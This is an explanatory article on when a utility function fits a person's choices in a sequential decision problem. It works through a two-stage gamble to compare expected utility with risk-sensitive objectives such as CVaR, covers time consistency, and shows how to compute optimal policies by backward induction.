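# When a utility function is incompatible with human choices in a sequential decision problem

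## The decision problem, its returns and the utility function

In decision theory, a utility function assigns each outcome a number that expresses how good it is for a particular person, and the standard rule is to choose the option with the highest average utility. In a sequential decision problem, the person makes several choices in a row, with chance events between them. A utility function is incompatible with the person's choices when a different strategy would have given a higher average utility under that function.

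Economists have long used utility functions to describe attitudes to risk. Utility functions have a related use in inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine learning program observes someone's behaviour and infers what that person is trying to achieve. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) pointed out that most methods of this kind assume a person who cares only about the average total reward. People facing real risks often behave differently. Lazzati and Metelli therefore added a utility function to the model and studied which utility functions are compatible with a given pattern of choices.

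### The two-stage game

In a simple example game, the player first receives €0 or €100 on a fair coin flip. After seeing the result, the player chooses between €50 for sure and a gamble that pays €120 or nothing with even chances. The gamble pays €60 on average, €10 more than the sure amount. The game adapts an example by Lazzati and Metelli, in which the gamble paid €200 instead of €120. They expected that a cautious person might take the €50 after receiving nothing but gamble after receiving €100.

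Mathematicians model such problems as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has states (the situations the player can be in), actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and a reward at each step. In the game, the rewards are euros and the actions are "safe" and "risky". The state at the second stage is the point of choice, and it is the same whichever way the coin fell. Lazzati and Metelli attach a fixed reward to every combination of state, action and time step, so in their version only the moves between states are random. The coin toss can be written in that form by adding two intermediate states before the choice, one that pays €100 and one that pays nothing.

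A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every situation that can arise. Here it has to cover both results of the coin, which gives four policies, and the names below put the action after €0 first. Safe–risky, for example, means taking the €50 after €0 and gambling after €100. Safe–safe and risky–risky are Markovian policies: the action depends only on the current state and the time step. The other two are not, because the player has to remember what the coin paid. (Adding the running total to the state would make all four Markovian, a device that helps with computing optimal policies, but it also changes the description of the problem.)

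The return is the total reward over all steps, and each policy produces a return distribution, which is the probability of each possible return. Under safe–risky, the coin gives nothing half the time, and the player ends with €50. The other half of the time, the player holds €100 and gambles, ending with either €100 or €220, each with an overall probability of one quarter. The return distributions of the other policies are calculated in the same way.

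| Policy | After €0 | After €100 | Return distribution | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe–safe | take €50 | take €50 | €50 (1/2), €150 (1/2) | €100 |
| Safe–risky | take €50 | gamble | €50 (1/2), €100 (1/4), €220 (1/4) | €105 |
| Risky–safe | gamble | take €50 | €0 (1/4), €120 (1/4), €150 (1/2) | €105 |
| Risky–risky | gamble | gamble | €0 (1/4), €100 (1/4), €120 (1/4), €220 (1/4) | €110 |

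Safe–risky and risky–safe have the same average return but very different distributions. Safe–risky always pays at least €50 and can pay €220, whereas risky–safe never pays more than €150 and pays nothing a quarter of the time. A player could also pick actions at random, but that only mixes the four policies' distributions.

One distribution first-order stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each amount of money, and a higher chance for some amount. Anyone who prefers more money to less will prefer the dominating distribution, whatever their attitude to risk.

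None of the four distributions in the game dominates another. For example, risky–risky has the highest average, but it gives only a three-in-four chance of reaching €50, which safe–safe guarantees. To rank them, we need to know how the player weighs a better chance of a large total against a worse chance of a modest one.

### Utility and the attitude to risk

The utility function U holds that information. It is an increasing function that gives each return a value, and the expected utility of a policy, written J(U, policy), is the average of U over the policy's return distribution. For safe–risky this is

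J(U, safe–risky) = ½ U(50) + ¼ U(100) + ¼ U(220).

The highest value that any policy reaches is J*(U), and a policy that reaches it is optimal for U.

The curvature of U represents the player's attitude to risk. An example is the gamble on its own, in which a player who starts with nothing receives either €120 or €0 with equal probability.

If U(x) = √x, the expected utility of the gamble is half of √120, about 5.48, which is also the utility of €30 for certain. That €30 is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount with the same utility as the gamble. A player with this utility function therefore prefers the safe €50. The square root is concave, meaning that each further euro adds less utility than the one before, so the certainty equivalent of any gamble is below its average payoff. With the linear utility U(x) = x, the certainty equivalent equals the average, €60, and the player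 gambles. With the convex utility U(x) = x², it is about €85, so the player would turn down €80 in cash to keep the gamble.

Daniel Bernoulli argued for concave utility in 1738, on the grounds that extra money is worth less to a person the more they already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives his example of a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing with even chances. A rich man would do well to buy the ticket for 9,000 ducats, but a pauper would not.

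The €100 from the coin has the same effect as the rich man's fortune in Bernoulli's example, on a smaller scale. After winning it, the player chooses between a total of €150 and an even chance of €100 or €220. Under the square root, the certainty equivalent of this gamble is about €154, slightly more than the safe total. So the player who refuses the gamble after €0 accepts it after €100, with the same utility function. The choice reverses because the square root curves sharply near zero and much less between 100 and 220. Lazzati and Metelli expected this pattern of cautious people, and a model in which the player cares only about the average cannot produce it.

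The curvature of the utility function affects choices only when outcomes are uncertain. If every action led to a known total, the largest total would be best under any strictly increasing utility function.

### What the numbers mean

Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed a way to measure utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with a choice between holidays, but it works equally well with money. If we set U(0) = 0 and U(220) = 1, then U(50) is the probability of winning €220, with nothing otherwise, that the person finds exactly as good as €50 for sure. This probability is about 23% for a person with linear utility and about 48% for a person whose utility is proportional to the square root of the amount.

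The two end points in this procedure are arbitrary. If a is a positive number and b is any number, replacing U with aU + b changes every policy's expected utility from J to aJ + b. The order of the policies stays the same, so U and aU + b express the same preferences. Certainty equivalents do not change either, since they are amounts of money.

Other changes to U do matter, even when they preserve the order of the outcomes. The square-root and square utility functions rank all sure amounts of money in the same order, but they imply opposite choices about the €120 gamble.

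Lazzati and Metelli fix the scale of U by requiring that a return of zero have utility 0 and that the largest possible return have utility equal to itself. Some such convention is needed to judge whether a difference in expected utility is large or small. It does not make one person's utilities comparable with another's, because two people can have the same preferences over every lottery even if one is delighted by the best prize and the other merely finds it the least bad.

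Why should anyone rank risky prospects by average utility in the first place? The best-known answer is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and it starts from four conditions on a person's preferences between them:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
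- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.

The theorem is that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function always gives the preferred lottery the higher expected utility. That function is unique except for the choice of a and b.

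Independence is the most important condition here, and the game illustrates it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states that if two compound lotteries use the same coin and have the same prize for heads, a person should rank them by what they offer for tails. Safe–safe and safe–risky are identical after €0, so a person who satisfies independence must rank them exactly as they would rank €150 for sure against an even chance of €100 or €220. Risky–safe and risky–risky also differ only after €100, and in the same way, so the person must rank that pair in the same direction. No utility function can represent the preferences of someone who ranks safe–safe above safe–risky and risky–risky above risky–safe.

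The theorem does not guarantee that people satisfy its conditions. Philosophers mostly treat expected utility as an account of how people should choose, while economists often treat it as a description of how they do choose. As a description, it makes wrong predictions in many real situations. A utility function may therefore fail to match someone's choices because it is the wrong function for that person, because the person made a mistake, or because they choose on some other principle.

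### A policy as a single lottery

The theorem concerns a single choice between lotteries, whereas the player in the game chooses after chance has already intervened. Lazzati and Metelli address this difference by treating the whole policy as the thing chosen. The prizes are the possible returns, and choosing a policy means choosing its return distribution, which is a lottery over those prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already applied preferences to entire plays of a game, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes.

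U therefore applies to the total, not to the separate payments. Lazzati and Metelli contrast their model with a 2024 model by Cao, Wu and Xu, in which the utility function applies to the reward of each stage. The two approaches lead to different best policies even in the small game. If the player takes the square root of each payment and adds up the results, the second choice is always between √50, about 7.07, and 5.48 for the gamble, whatever the coin paid, and safe–safe is the best policy. If the square root applies to the total, the player should gamble after €100. Anyone testing a utility function against a person's choices has to decide first which approach to use, because the same function can pass the test under one and fail it under the other.

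Treating a policy as one lottery over totals also makes assumptions that may be false of a given person, including that only the total matters. If a player wins €100 on the coin and then loses the gamble, the model values the €100 they are left with the same as €100 received without a gamble, ignoring any disappointment. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* stresses that in many problems one should evaluate the entire course of events and not just how it ends. A total return does this only partly, because it counts every payment but leaves out their order and the alternatives the player missed.

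Another assumption is that people carry out their plans. Decision theorists disagree about whether a one-off choice and a sequence of choices are the same kind of problem. Their usual example is Ulysses, who must decide before he reaches the sirens whether to have himself tied to the mast. He cannot carry out the plan that looks best beforehand, sailing past unbound, because he will stop once he hears the song. Even without such a temptation, a player in the two-stage game may intend to take the €50 after a bad coin toss and then gamble when the moment comes. The policy to test is the one the player actually follows, and a single round reveals only the player's choice after that round's coin result.

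Given a person's policy and its return distribution, we can ask whether a particular utility function is compatible with the policy, and whether any utility function is. For example, the square root is incompatible with the policy of a player who always takes the safe €50, because under it the gamble is better after €100. The gap between J*(U) and J(U, safe–safe) measures how badly it fits. Another concave function, U(x) = ln(1 + x), where ln is the natural logarithm, is entirely compatible with the same policy. It bends more sharply than the square root, and under it the safe €50 is the better choice after either result of the coin.

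## Expected utility compared with other risk-sensitive objectives

Testing a utility function against someone's policy assumes that the person ranks policies by expected utility, but people might rank them in other ways. A risk-sensitive objective is any criterion that depends on more of the return distribution than its mean. Lazzati and Metelli mention two popular ones besides their own. One weighs the average return against the variance of the return, and the other depends only on the worst outcomes. A policy that is optimal under one objective may be suboptimal under another, so the result of a test can depend on the objective chosen.

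### Ways to score a return distribution

In the formulas below, G stands for the return of a policy and E for an average over its return distribution. Expected utility is

J(U, policy) = E[U(G)].

Besides von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Lazzati and Metelli gave three reasons for building on expected utility: with a linear U it reduces to the ordinary model of a person who cares only about average earnings, it lets the best choice depend on past earnings, and its optimal policies are practical to compute. Expected utility is also very flexible because U can be any increasing function, which makes it easier to fit to a person's choices and harder to refute.

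The entropic criterion has only one free number, β, which is positive and larger for more cautious people:

entropic score = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βG)].

*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for costs, with the signs reversed. As β approaches zero, the score approaches the average return. The criterion is a special case of expected utility because it ranks policies exactly as the exponential utility function U(x) = 1 − exp(−βx) does. The score is the certainty equivalent under that function.

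Exponential utility is unusual in that adding €100 to every outcome adds exactly €100 to the certainty equivalent. In the two-stage game, this means that the coin toss doesn't affect the later choice. Whatever the result of the toss, a player gambles if β is below about 0.0057 per euro and takes the €50 if β is higher. This is convenient because the player needs no memory. Santos and colleagues point out that Markovian policies are always sufficient under this criterion when the objective is an ordinary total. But the same property also means that no value of β explains a player who strictly prefers the €50 after a bad toss and the gamble after a good one.

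Mean minus variance is the simplest objective to explain:

mean–variance score = E[G] − λ Var(G),

where λ sets how much the person dislikes variability. It needs only two statistics of the distribution. The trouble is that variance treats a surprisingly good result in the same way as a surprisingly bad one. Suppose that λ is 0.03 per euro and a player can have either €50 for sure or the return distribution of safe–safe, which is an even chance of €50 or €150. The second option can't pay less than the first and pays €100 more half the time. However, its average is 100 and its variance is 2,500, so it scores 100 − 75 = 25 and loses to the sure €50. The player has turned down a free chance of €100. No increasing utility function could recommend that.

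Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, avoids this problem. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) defines it as the expected value in a tail of the distribution. For example, CVaR at 50% is the average return over the worst half of the distribution. The percentage is easy to interpret, and improving an outcome never lowers the score. But a person who maximises CVaR at 50% ignores the better half of the distribution, so they would not give up a cent in the worse half to turn €150 into €1 million in the better half.

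Rank-dependent utility changes the treatment of probabilities. List the possible returns from the smallest, x₁, upwards. The score is

U(x₁) + w(P(G ≥ x₂)) [U(x₂) − U(x₁)] + w(P(G ≥ x₃)) [U(x₃) − U(x₂)] + …

The person is sure of getting at least x₁. Each step up to a better outcome is weighted by w(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If w(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If w(p) = p², the person is pessimistic, and a 75% chance of doing better counts as only 56%. CVaR at 50% is the special case where U is linear and w is zero up to p = 1/2, then rises linearly to one at p = 1.

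The main argument for weighting probabilities is that it can describe choices that expected utility can't. The best-known of these come from the French economist Maurice Allais. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, gives the standard version:

- The first choice is between $1 million for sure and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
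- The second choice is between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million.

Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Under expected utility, the first preference implies that 0.11 U($1m) is greater than 0.10 U($5m) + 0.01 U(0), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both. Rank-dependent utility fits both preferences with a square-root utility and the probability weighting function w(p) = p². The sure million scores 1,000 and the gamble about 992, while the 10% chance of $5 million scores about 22 and the 11% chance of $1 million about 12.

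Prospect theory, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, combines probability weighting with a reference point. People see outcomes as gains or losses relative to that point, and losses weigh more than equal gains. An advantage of the theory is that it was designed to describe behaviour, but a tester must also decide where the reference point lies. A player who wins €100 on the coin and then loses the gamble might see the remaining €100 as a gain or as a failure to win more.

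The table applies several of these objectives to the two-stage game. All scores are in euros, and the square-root row gives certainty equivalents.

| Objective | Safe–safe | Safe–risky | Risky–safe | Risky–risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 100 | 105 | 105 | 110 |
| Expected utility, U(x) = √x | 93.3 | 94.9 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Entropic, β = 0.01 | 88.0 | 86.1 | 82.8 | 81.0 |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.0025 | 93.8 | 92.9 | 95.4 | 94.8 |
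| CVaR at 50% | 50 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

Every policy is the best in at least one row. Risky–safe is the worst policy under the square-root utility but the best under both mean minus variance and CVaR.

### Independence and plans that last

Most of the alternatives to expected utility violate the independence condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. In symbols, the condition is that, for any lotteries A, B and Q and any probability p greater than zero,

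A is at least as good as B if and only if pA + (1 − p)Q is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)Q.

The condition has a direct consequence for sequences of choices, although it appears to concern single ones. Lotito illustrates this with an urn that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described in 1968. The urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins a fixed prize, Q. A white ball gives the player a choice between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. At 8.55 the player announces what they will choose if the ball is white, at 9.00 they draw, and at 9.05 they choose.

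The announcement at 8.55 is the first Allais choice if Q is $1 million and the second if Q is nothing. A person with the usual Allais preferences will plan to take the sure million in the first case and to gamble in the second. But at 9.05, with a white ball on the table, the remaining options are the same in both cases. Someone who looks only at those options will make the same choice both times and break one of the two plans.

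This cannot happen to someone who maximises expected utility. In the two-stage game,

J(U, policy) = ½ (expected utility after €0) + ½ (expected utility after €100).

The player's action after €0 affects only the first term, and their action after €100 affects only the second, so the best policy maximises each term separately. Once the coin has landed, only one term remains, and the action that maximised it is still the best. The same argument applies to any number of stages.

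*Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes an objective as time consistent if the policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal at every later stage, whatever random outcomes have occurred by then. The paper states that only expectations and worst-case measures can be broken down stage by stage in a way that ensures time consistency. The entropic criterion also qualifies because it ranks policies by an expected utility.

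### How a CVaR player changes plan

Under CVaR, the two branches of the game cannot be optimised separately. Under risky–safe, the worst half of the distribution is €0 and €120, an average of €60. Under safe–safe and safe–risky, the worst half is €50 for certain. Under risky–risky, it is €0 and €100, an average of €50. A player who maximises CVaR at 50% will therefore plan to gamble after €0 and take the safe option after €100.

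Suppose the coin then gives €0. If the player applies CVaR at 50% again to what remains, the safe option scores 50 and the gamble scores 0, because the gamble pays nothing in the worst half of cases. So the player takes the €50, even though the plan was to gamble after this result.

This violates independence. On their own, €50 for sure scores higher than the gamble, but if we mix each with the same even chance of €150, the mixture containing the gamble scores higher. The €150 fills the better half of the distribution, so the whole gamble, including its winning outcome, falls into the worst half, where its average of €60 beats the sure €50.

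Mean minus variance has the same defect. With λ = 0.0025, the player in the table also plans risky–safe. But if the coin pays €100, the gamble scores 160 − 9 = 151 and the safe option scores 150, so the player gambles instead of following the plan.

Lotito's review describes three ways in which people might deal with such a conflict:

- A myopic player does not see it coming. They plan risky–safe and then take the €50.
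- A sophisticated player predicts their own later choice and considers only the plans that they will carry out. In this game that leaves safe–safe. Before the toss, they would pay up to €10 for someone else to place the bet on their behalf.
- A resolute player gambles after €0 because that was the plan, even though they would now rather take the €50.

Only the myopic player can be exploited. If this player holds safe–safe and someone offers to swap it for risky–safe for a fee of €5, the player accepts because 55 is more than 50. If the coin pays nothing, the player pays another €5 to swap back and ends with €40 instead of €50. If the coin pays €100, the player ends with €145 instead of €150, so the player is worse off either way. Gustafsson (2022) uses such arguments, called money pumps, to defend each axiom of expected utility.

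Experimenters have studied the distinction between the three types of player by asking people for a plan and then watching whether they keep to it.

### Hammond and Machina

In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), the economist Peter Hammond argued that the possibility of changing plans shows that it is irrational to use any objective that violates independence, which includes CVaR. His *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992) gives a shorter account.

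Hammond starts with a rule that recommends actions at every decision point of a decision tree, and he requires three things of it. The rule must cover every finite tree. It must be consistent, meaning that it makes the same recommendation at a decision point whether we treat that point as part of a larger tree or as the start of a new one. It must also be consequentialist, meaning that if two trees offer the same set of probability distributions over consequences, the rule selects the same distributions from both, even if the trees have different shapes.

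Hammond shows that these requirements imply a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence. He also needs continuity to derive expected utility. Without it, someone could rank lotteries by the probability of the best outcome and consider anything else only to break ties, and no utility function represents that ranking.

Hammond regards consistency as almost a tautology, because a person who reaches a decision point faces only the rest of the tree. Consequentialism is a more substantive assumption because, combined with consistency, it implies that branches chance has ruled out cannot affect the choice.

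Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected that step. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, summarise his objection that Hammond's consequentialism is a version, for sequences of choices, of the separability that people with non-expected-utility preferences already reject. For these people, the value of what happens in one branch depends on what might have happened in another, so assuming that they ignore the other branches once the uncertainty is resolved assumes the point in dispute.

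In Machina's view, a risk that someone ran but that did not materialize has been "borne", or used up, but still matters. When choosing later, the person should compare complete distributions, including the branches that did not occur. In the game, a CVaR player who has received €0 would still compare risky–safe, at 60, with safe–safe, at 50. They would gamble as planned and refuse the second swap in the money pump. Lotito treats this player as essentially the same as the resolute one.

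In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. The daughter wins the toss, and the son asks for another, because his mother has said that a toss is better than giving the treat to his sister. She refuses, since he has already had his chance. Gul and Lantto object that examples like this seem to depend on fairness and on the prize being indivisible, and they think such examples matter less for a theory of rational choice under risk.

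Hammond's general reply to cases of this type is to describe the consequences more fully. "The daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" and "the daughter gets the treat because her mother chose her" can count as different outcomes. He accepts that consequentialism becomes a tautology if we can always add to the consequences, but he would rather argue about which consequences are relevant. If we apply his reply to the game and treat the relevant outcome as "€100 after losing a gamble" and not just €100, utility is no longer a function of the return, and a test that uses only the return distribution no longer applies.

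Machina's position also has a difficulty, because a player who takes past risks into account has to decide where the problem began. It isn't obvious why a coin toss that has already landed should still affect the player's choice but last week's lottery ticket should not.

Gul and Lantto took a middle position, requiring consequentialism only when the options at a later point were all available at the start and still include the best of the original options, so that there is nothing to be disappointed about. Together with consistency, continuity and a preference for dominating lotteries, this weaker requirement is equivalent to betweenness, under which a person who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Betweenness is weaker than independence and permits the Allais choices.

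CVaR fails even this test. At the 50% level, CVaR assigns 50 to both a sure €50 and a three-in-four chance of €100, but only 37.5 to a 50–50 mixture of the two. Defending CVaR as a rational objective for planning therefore requires something close to Machina's full position.

If expected utility describes a person's choices, the plan they state in advance should match the choices they make at each step, so a tester can use either. Under CVaR or rank-dependent utility, the two can differ, so the tester must also specify whether the person is myopic, sophisticated or resolute.

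### CVaR as a family of utility functions

Although CVaR breaks the independence condition, it has a close connection with expected utility. We can write it as

CVaR at level α = maximum over b of E[b − max(b − G, 0)/α],

where b is a threshold amount of money. For a fixed b, the expression in brackets is a utility function. It rises in a straight line up to b and is flat above it. Apart from the choice of scale, it is the function min(G, b), which counts every return above b as if it were b.

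In the game, the best threshold for risky–safe is €120. We can therefore give a player the utility function min(return, 120) and calculate the expected utility of each policy:

- Risky–safe: ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 120 + ½ × 120 = 90
- Safe–safe: ½ × 50 + ½ × 120 = 85
- Risky–risky: ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 100 + ½ × 120 = 85
- Safe–risky: ½ × 50 + ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 120 = 80

Risky–safe is optimal again. Lazzati and Metelli require U to be strictly increasing, and this U is flat above €120, but a slight upward slope there would not change which policy is optimal.

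The agreement is not peculiar to this game. Maximising CVaR means searching for the best combination of policy and threshold, and the winning policy must be the best one for the winning threshold. So any policy that maximises CVaR from the start also maximises expected utility for some function of the form min(return, b). A tester who sees only the policy in one problem cannot tell the two objectives apart. (Mean minus variance gives no such guarantee, since it can lead to a dominated choice that no increasing utility function fits.)

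A second problem can distinguish the two objectives. If we remove the coin toss and offer only the choice between €50 and the €120 gamble, the player with utility min(return, 120) still gambles, because the gamble has an expected utility of 60 and the €50 has a utility of 50. The player who maximises CVaR at 50% takes the €50. This player's threshold has moved from €120 to €50 because the problem has changed, whereas a utility function is supposed to stay the same.

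Santos and colleagues show that the entropic criterion also has a form with a threshold. Moving the threshold only rescales the exponential utility function, so the ranking of policies stays the same and the same utility function can be used for every problem.

### Scoring once or stage by stage

The scores in the table are all static, meaning that they apply a formula once, at the start, to the distribution of the total. A nested risk measure applies a formula at each stage, working backward from the last to the first. It replaces each later choice with its score and treats those scores as the outcomes of the stage before.

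Nested CVaR at 50% is calculated backwards from the second stage of the game. After €0, the safe option scores 50 and the gamble 0. After €100, the safe option scores 150 and the gamble 100. The coin makes these two branches equally likely, so a policy's overall score is the lower of its two second-stage scores. Safe–safe and safe–risky both score 50, and the other two policies score 0. Risky–safe, the best policy under static CVaR, is therefore tied for last. A player who also picks the higher-scoring action at each decision point will choose safe–safe and never want to change it.

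*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) compares the fixed, precommitted and nested ways of using CVaR. The fixed version re-applies the same percentage to whatever remains, as the myopic player does. The precommitted version keeps to the evaluation made at the start. All three agree at the extremes, where CVaR becomes the average or the worst case.

Time consistency is the main argument for nested measures. *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2015) cites a 2010 proof by Andrzej Ruszczyński that a time-consistent way of measuring risk over time can take this nested form. However, *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that nested measures are typically hard to interpret.

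Nested CVaR objectives are also more pessimistic than their percentage suggests. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives an example in which the worst half of all runs have a cost of either 2 or 4, so the static CVaR is 3. The nested CVaR is 4 because it assumes bad luck at both steps. Similarly, the nested score of 0 for risky–risky describes the worst quarter of its results, because it takes the worst half of the worst half.

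Another way to make CVaR consistent is to let the percentage change as the problem unfolds. Under risky–safe, the worst half of the distribution consists of everything that can happen after €0. After a bad toss, the player should therefore use CVaR at 100%, which is the plain average, and the gamble is better, at €60 against €50. After a good toss, they should use CVaR at 0%, which is the worst case, and the safe option is better, at €150 against €100, so the player sticks to the plan. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes earlier work that breaks CVaR down in this way, with a risk level that depends on chance.

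*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) gives a more general result. Under a stated assumption, it shows how to construct risk measures for the separate stages so that a given Markovian policy is time consistent. We therefore can't infer someone's objective just from the fact that they always stick to their plan. They may be maximising expected utility, or their attitude to risk may change between stages in a way that keeps the plan consistent.

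### Totals, steps and patterns of visits

If utility applies to each payment separately, as in the model by Cao, Wu and Xu, the player maximises E[U(r₁) + U(r₂) + …], where r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at each step. This objective is time consistent and needs no memory of past earnings. But the curvature of U then represents both the player's attitude to risk and a preference for even payments. If U is the square root, receiving €25 twice has a utility of 10, while receiving nothing and then €50 has a utility of about 7.1. The player prefers the even payments although no risk is involved. When U applies to the total, the two sequences are equally good, and curvature represents only the attitude to risk.

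Economists who study saving and investment have tried to model attitudes to time separately from attitudes to risk. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) point out in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* that, for general sets of choices, standard models can't combine this separation with both time consistency and indifference to when a risk is resolved. Summing utility over steps does not separate the two attitudes. In the two-stage game, the problem does not arise if a euro is worth the same whenever it comes, as applying U to the total assumes.

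Santos and colleagues study general-utility Markov decision processes, in which the objective depends on how often the decision-maker visits each state and takes each action there, rather than on total money. Their example is a robot that should divide its time as evenly as possible among three rooms. Moving between rooms 0 and 1 is harmless, but trying to enter room 2 may damage the robot permanently. A policy that tries for room 2 sometimes produces very even exploration and sometimes leaves the robot stuck, while a policy that alternates between rooms 0 and 1 always gives the same middling result.

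Earlier work on such problems covered only expected performance, whereas Santos and colleagues apply the entropic criterion to the whole distribution of results. The policy that tries for room 2 scores better than the alternating policy when β is low and worse when β is high. They use "utility" in a different sense, to mean the function of visits, and β separately expresses the attitude to risk. The expected utility of a return also fits this framework, because a return is a weighted count of visits and U is a function of that count.

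A player with an entropic objective over total reward never needs to remember past rewards. In general-utility problems, the best policy may depend on the past even when the decision-maker is risk-neutral, because the value of visiting a room depends on where the robot has already been. A person whose choices change with their history may therefore have a curved utility for money, as in the two-stage game, or may care about something other than the total.

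## Computing the policy that is optimal for a given utility

To decide whether a policy is optimal for a utility function U, we need J*(U), the highest expected utility that any policy can reach. The two-stage game has only four policies, so we can score them all, but longer problems have far too many. If the player repeats the coin toss and choice ten times, the coin results alone can form 1,024 different sequences by the tenth choice, and a policy has to specify an action for each.

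The usual solution is to work backwards from the last step. We find the best action in each state at that step and record the average reward it brings. Then we move back one step, use those numbers to find the best actions there, and repeat until we reach the start. The method needs only one number for each state and time step. It works for a player with linear utility because the money they already have adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect which option is best.

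With a curved utility function, the best action can depend on past earnings, as it does with the square root in the two-stage game. The state does not record those earnings, so one number per state is not enough to find the optimal policy.

### Adding the running total to the state

Bäuerle and Rieder (2014), in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, solved the problem by putting past earnings into the state. They wrote mainly about a decision-maker who wants to keep costs down, but the method is the same for rewards:

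1. Replace each state s with a pair (s, y), where y is the total earned so far. The player starts with y = 0.
2. When an action earns a reward r, change y to y + r. The chances of moving between the original states stay as they were.
3. Pay nothing along the way. At the end, pay the player U(y), the utility of the final total.
4. Solve this new problem backwards in the ordinary way.

The last step works because the new problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. The player wants the highest average payment, and the only payment is the utility at the end. If Vₙ(s, y) is the highest expected utility the player can still reach with n steps left, then

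V₀(s, y) = U(y),

Vₙ(s, y) = maximum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ₋₁(s′, y + r(s, a)),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The value at the start, with all the steps left and y = 0, is J*(U).

The idea of carrying a summary of the past goes back to David Kreps in 1977. Bäuerle and Rieder proved that, if U is continuous and strictly increasing, some policy that depends only on the time, the state and the running total does as well as any policy that uses the complete history. This is because expected utility depends only on the final total, and two players in the same state at the same time with the same running total can achieve the same distributions of final totals, however they got there. Wu and Xu (2023), in *Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Process and Learning under General Utility Functions*, proved the same result for problems in which the rewards themselves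 are random.

If someone gambles after winning €100 on a coin flip but refuses the same gamble after earning €100 safely, a utility function that depends only on total money can fit both choices only if the gamble and the alternative have the same expected utility.

The same calculation gives the expected utility of the policy a person actually follows, as long as that policy depends only on the time, the state and the running total. At each step, we replace the maximum over actions with the value of the person's action.

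### The optimal policies of the two-stage game

At the point of choice, the running total is either 0 or 100. The table gives the expected utility of each action in both cases, for three utility functions.

| Utility function | Total so far | Take €50 | Gamble | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U(x) = x | €0 | 50 | 60 | gamble |
| U(x) = x | €100 | 150 | 160 | gamble |
| U(x) = √x | €0 | 7.07 | 5.48 | take €50 |
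| U(x) = √x | €100 | 12.25 | 12.42 | gamble |
| U(x) = 1 − exp(−x/100) | €0 | 0.393 | 0.349 | take €50 |
| U(x) = 1 − exp(−x/100) | €100 | 0.777 | 0.761 | take €50 |

We compute J*(U) by taking the better action in each row and averaging over the coin flip. With linear utility, J*(U) is 110 and the optimal policy is risky–risky. With square-root utility, it is ½(7.07 + 12.42) = 9.74 and the optimal policy is safe–risky. With exponential utility, it is 0.585 and the optimal policy is safe–safe.

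The square-root player's choice is clearer after €0 than after €100. Taking the gamble after €0 would lower the player's certainty equivalent by €20, while refusing it after €100 would lower it by only about €4.

We can also ask how much the coin would have to pay before this player gambles. The safe total and the gamble are equally good when

√(y + 50) = ½√y + ½√(y + 120),

and the solution is y = 40. The player takes the €50 when they hold less than €40 and gambles when they hold more. For U(x) = ln(1 + x), which also leads to safe–safe in the game, the same calculation gives €124. That player is cautious after both coin results only because €100 is less than €124, and would gamble after a win if the coin paid €200.

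### Why exponential utility ignores past earnings

The exponential player has no such switching point and would take the €50 even if the coin paid €1,000. Let y be what the player already has and G what they will still earn. Then

exp(−β(y + G)) = exp(−βy) × exp(−βG).

Maximising expected utility means minimising the average of this expression. The factor exp(−βy) is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. After €0, the safe action falls short of the maximum utility of 1 by 0.607 and the gamble by 0.651. After €100, the shortfalls are 0.223 and 0.239. Both are about 0.37 times as large as before, so the safe action is still better.

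The running total therefore drops out of the whole backward calculation, as Bäuerle and Rieder showed. We can store one certainty equivalent for each state and time step instead:

Cₙ(s) = maximum over a of { r(s, a) − (1/β) ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−βCₙ₋₁(s′)) }.

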